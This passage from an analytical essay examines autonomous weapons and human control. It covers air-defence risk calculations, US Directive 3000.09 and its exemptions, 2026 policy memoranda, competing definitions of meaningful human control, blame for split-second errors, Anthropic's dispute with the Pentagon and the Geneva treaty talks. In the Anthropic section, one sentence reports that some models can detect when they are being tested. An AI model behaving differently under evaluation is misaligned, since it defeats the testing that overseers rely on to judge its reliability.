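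Officials can also limit where the system may fire. Suppose a ban on firing near the airport's flight paths removes 80% of the risk to airliners but also 20% of the benefit, so that the system saves 4.8 lives a month. If the original risk was 5%, the ban cuts it to 1% and turns a net loss of 1.5 lives a month into a net gain of 3.3. If the original risk was 1%, the net gain stays at 4.5 lives a month. Officials could therefore field the restricted system without knowing which risk was correct, provided that the machine enforces the ban.

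The estimate of six lives saved a month is also uncertain. If the system saves only two, the break-even risk falls to 1.3%. Manufacturers and commanders have reasons to overestimate the benefit, and a drone that the system shoots down might not have killed anyone. The calculation also counts every life equally, although soldiers at a base, unlike passengers on an airliner, have accepted some danger.

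## Rules and arguments about what counts as human control

The counter-drone calculation does not settle who may accept a risk to an airliner on the passengers' behalf, or how much that person has to know first. The main US rule on this is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It neither bans weapons that choose their own targets nor requires a person to approve each shot.

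### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It adds that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A captain can therefore comply with the directive whether they switch a gun to automatic mode or insist on approving each burst.

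The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a general class, like one model of aircraft, does not.

This distinction matters when a commander might give a single order against a raid of twenty missiles. A commander who points to the twenty tracks on the screen has selected a group, whereas one who orders fire at any fast object from the north for the next six hours has described a class. A weapon that carries out the second order is autonomous. The distinction is sensible because in the first case the objects already exist and somebody can look at them, although it means less if they have been on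 the screen for only 8 seconds.

Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must also keep to the time and area the commander intended, and stop or ask the operator if they can't. The directive gives no figures for these requirements. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but "sufficient confidence" could mean 29 successful trials or 2,995. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Some unintended engagements are therefore expected, and the officials who approve the weapon decide how many are acceptable.

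AI in weapons must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that in the GAO survey of ten projects, four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which GAO's review director said was not a formal instruction, so the misalignment does not prove that anyone broke the directive. The division that helps project teams apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

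### Which weapons skip the senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff belong to both groups, but the third official differs. Before fielding, the officials must verify that crews can exercise judgment with the weapon, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

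Most air defences appear to be exempt from needing senior officials' approval. The exemption covers weapons that operators supervise and that select "materiel targets" (equipment) to protect crewed ships or occupied bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks". Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode seem to qualify. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review.

There are good reasons to treat these weapons differently, since the crew knows what it is protecting and a late shot is useless. But the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and operators are least able to do that in the attacks the exemption is for. In the earlier examples, the crew had no time to examine a single track of the faster missile, and in a raid of twenty slower missiles the weapon fired at sixteen that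 the crew had not examined. Supporters of the exemption can answer that an operator who stops the weapon after one wrong shot still prevents the next. That is a fair answer if the first shot hit a friendly drone, but hitting an airliner would already be unacceptable damage.

A counter-drone gun that protects a base under supervision would probably be exempt as well. Its safety would then depend on the ordinary approvals, which Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 is meant to speed up. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That wording is balanced, but the faster procedures apply to a class of weapon that already avoids the highest level of review.

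For weapons that aren't exempt, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The rules on testing and human judgment still apply, but the senior officials no longer check that developers have followed them. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, passed by the U.S. Congress, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice can arrive after the weapon has been used in combat, and the section gives Congress no power to block the waiver.

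### The 2026 memorandum and the targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It does not say whether to keep the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. For a weapon that fires within seconds, this requirement raises the same difficulty as the directive's definition of supervision.

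The Pentagon appears not to have published an updated directive by the end of November, almost three months after the deadline. It could have issued one without announcing it, although the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI but allowed 120 days for them, so the new weapons policy was due a month before the test methods it would presumably rely on.

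The Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

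A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply describes current practice, so it doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. The reply is harder to reconcile with Phalanx, which selects and fires at targets by itself in automatic mode. The official may not have counted older weapons that follow written rules as "AI technologies", but Vice Admiral Hill had used the term for such weapons in 2019.

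The doctrine's argument from speed is also weaker for attacks than for air defence. Defenders have to act before an incoming missile hits, whereas commanders choosing what to attack can often set the pace themselves, as Israeli officers said happened in Gaza. Exceptions include a mobile launcher that is about to fire or drive away.

### The case for authorising fire in advance

Supporters of advance authorisation can argue from three premises. The first is that a commander who sets the type of target, the place and the duration has already exercised judgment. The second is that the setting is predictable enough for that judgment to still be correct when the weapon fires. The third is that waiting for someone to approve each shot would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

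Critics of the claim about judgment say that the commander judges only a description of the target and never considers the actual object that the weapon destroys. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and both duties depend on what is actually at the place attacked. Supporters reply that armies have long used force in this way, for example by laying mines. That precedent is awkward for them because most states have since banned anti-personnel mines, largely because these explode whether a soldier or a civilian steps on them.

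A better reply, based on the accidents, is that people who decide in the last minute are often judging a description too. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and the captain of *Vincennes* was told that an F-14 was descending towards him. A commander with six hours to check flight schedules and narrow the criteria could make a better decision than either of them. But commanders have to use the time, and nobody had used it to narrow the criteria that the Tornado matched.

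The claim about predictability depends heavily on how long the authorisation lasts. Suppose that a harmless aircraft matching the description turns up once in 200 hours on average. If such arrivals are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−hours ÷ 200)

This comes to about 0.25% for half an hour and 3% for six hours. If a ship left its weapons in automatic mode for 235 days, the period over which Janes counted *Carney*'s engagements, the expected number of such aircraft would be about 28.

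Critics can add that the facts may change even within a short period. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, and commanders reassigned some of the aircraft that the crew of *Gettysburg* thought had landed. Supporters can reply that commanders should make the authorisation short and let it lapse when circumstances change. A short authorisation works when crews know roughly when to expect an attack, as those at Al Udeid did. In the Red Sea, crews often couldn't know in which half hour an attack would come. An authorisation also can't lapse in response to a changed flight plan unless somebody tells the ship about the change.

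Whether waiting for approval leads to more deaths depends on the attack. In the raid of twenty missiles, an operator approving each shot could approve only six. If interceptors stop 80% of their targets, an average of 11.2 more missiles would get through than if the ship had fired at all twenty, causing 112 more deaths at ten per missile. A single order for the whole raid would cause as many expected deaths only if it carried a 37% chance of destroying an airliner with 300 people aboard. If the crew sees one slow drone seven minutes away, it can make a radio call without losing a shot, and the case for firing without approval largely disappears.

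The same weapon might face both attacks in one night, so no fixed mode suits both. A navy could allow automatic fire only when there are more tracks than the crew can examine. But the machine would be counting the tracks, and it could miscount. In November 1979, test data appeared on NORAD's screens as a mass attack, and a system with this rule would have switched itself to automatic mode.

### Four accounts of human control

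Many critics of the American directive want "meaningful human control" instead, but they define it in different ways. The term "autonomous weapons" is also disputed, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means.

A hard case helps show where definitions of control differ. A warship spends six hours in a strait with its close-in gun in automatic mode. The gun fires at anything that comes within 2 km, flies below 1,000 m and approaches faster than 100 m/s. Airliners use a route that passes 10 km away and much higher. One of them has an engine fire after take-off, descends, and turns towards the ship at 120 m/s, on course to meet all three criteria. An operator who notices the turn has 67 seconds to stop the gun before the airliner comes within 2 km.

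Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2016, it listed what such control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It also says that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control. On this view, semi-automatic mode does not guarantee control, which fits the experiments in which people followed wrong advice.

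In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. It also suggested limiting use to situations where no civilians are present. The ship's gun fits most of these limits because it fires at missiles within a small area, but the air route puts civilians nearby. The captain would have to move the ship, block part of the gun's field of fire or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

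In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the gun fires. The gun in the example fails the tracking condition because it measures only distance, height and speed, so the captain's wish to spare airliners has no effect on it.

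The Australian researcher Kate Devitt argued for "meaningful human command" in a 2023 paper. She bases the idea on advance care directives, in which patients write down what doctors should do if they later become unable to decide. A commander would likewise write an "advance control directive" before deployment, with time to deliberate, and take responsibility for what the weapon did under it. The idea suits engagements that last seconds, but patients accept risks to themselves, whereas the commander would be accepting risks for others, such as airline passengers, who have not agreed to them. The commander would also have to foresee the case of an airliner in distress when writing the directive.

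The table applies the four accounts to two ways of operating the gun. The verdicts are interpretations, since none of the accounts was written for this case.

| Account | An operator can veto but sees only the gun's display | Nobody watches, but the gun checks civilian transponders and cannot fire towards the route |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails, because the operator doesn't know what is around the ship | Fails, because nobody can intervene |
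| ICRC | Probably fails, with civilians nearby and weak supervision | Fails on supervision, but limits the danger to civilians |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails on tracking | Can pass, if someone understands the gun and accepts responsibility |
| Devitt | Depends on the written limits | Can pass, if the commander set the limits knowingly |

The unwatched gun is more likely to spare this airliner, so an account that always requires a person to be able to intervene would rule out the safer arrangement. This counts against such accounts, but an operator with good information might notice something that nobody anticipated when setting the limits, such as a rescue helicopter approaching from the other side. A navy could use both safeguards, though an enemy who learned that the gun cannot fire towards the air route might send missiles from there.

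### Who answers for a mistake made in seconds

After most of the accidents, investigators asked whether an individual near the weapon had acted reasonably. The Navy cleared the captain of *Vincennes* and blamed the captain of *Gettysburg*, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten people over Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile system.

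The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure. The term fits the tactical director fairly well, since the Army later changed the controls that had turned his order into a launch, but it fits the Iranian commander less well because he fired without the approval he was supposed to wait for.

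People can fairly be held responsible for a mistake only if they had the information, time and means to avoid it. An operator with 8 seconds and one display usually has none of these. Other people had them earlier, such as the officer who chose automatic mode, the planner who routed friendly aircraft past the battery, or the official who accepted a test that left out the crew. The targeting doctrine partly reflects this view, since it makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever automated tools they use.

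The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible when a weapon that makes its own choices kills someone. The programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. He thought it was wrong to use a weapon if no one could fairly take responsibility for the deaths it caused.

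His argument is strongest for errors that nobody could have foreseen. If tests show that a weapon fires at the wrong object once in a thousand engagements, a commander who uses it has accepted that rate and can be held responsible for it. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for an unforeseen error, but armies also have unforeseen accidents with ordinary shells, and a government can compensate the victims without finding a guilty individual. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Criminal law would rarely apply to such cases, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and these crews believed they were under attack.

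Spreading responsibility further back risks leaving a dozen people with a little of it each and nobody answerable for the result. The RAF's Tornado inquiry came close to this by listing eight factors without ranking them. A signature helps because it identifies someone who claimed beforehand that the weapon was safe enough. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. If a crew could not have known better, whoever signed that certificate would have something to explain. But the directive's exemption removes the most senior signatures from air defence, where the operator has the least time and can least fairly be blamed.

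### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, asked for assurances in its contract that the military would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

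According to NDTV, Anthropic insists that the technology is not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Good enough test results could resolve the objection about reliability, but the demand for a human decision would remain. That demand would also rule out automatic missile defence if Anthropic applied it to every weapon.

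The published evidence supports the claim about reliability for language models. The Pentagon's own manual for testing AI-enabled weapons leaves out generative AI until test methods mature, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Hegseth's standard of lawful use does not cover reliability. A weapon can be legal but unreliable, which is why Directive 3000.09 requires testing as well as a legal review. The Pentagon could fairly answer that any such weapon would still have to pass those tests, with or without a clause in the contract.

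The Pentagon has a better argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and an army can't base its plans on a tool that a company may withdraw during a war. Trump's June memorandum addresses the second point, ordering that no company should be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. But a company that refuses in advance to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe isn't withdrawing it during a war, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

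Anthropic sued over two government measures, the ban on federal use and the supply chain label. AP's June account reports no ruling on the merits. A judgment on these measures could settle whether the government may punish a supplier in this way without deciding how reliable the supplier's models are in a weapon.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

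The parties agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and pointed to an October resolution by a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

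Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the earlier discussions, because the experts now have to produce a text. But the parties would still have to adopt that text by consensus, so any of the three states that opposed binding rules could block such rules again. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

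Even the treaty that the ICRC wants would probably leave most missile defences in service, because it would restrict weapons that fire at incoming missiles without banning them. The effect on their crews would depend largely on how the experts define supervision. A gun in automatic mode that gives its operator 8 seconds to veto would pass if the text requires only that the operator be able to switch it off. But if the operator must have enough time and information to recognise an airliner, many of the systems now in use would not meet the requirement during a large raid.
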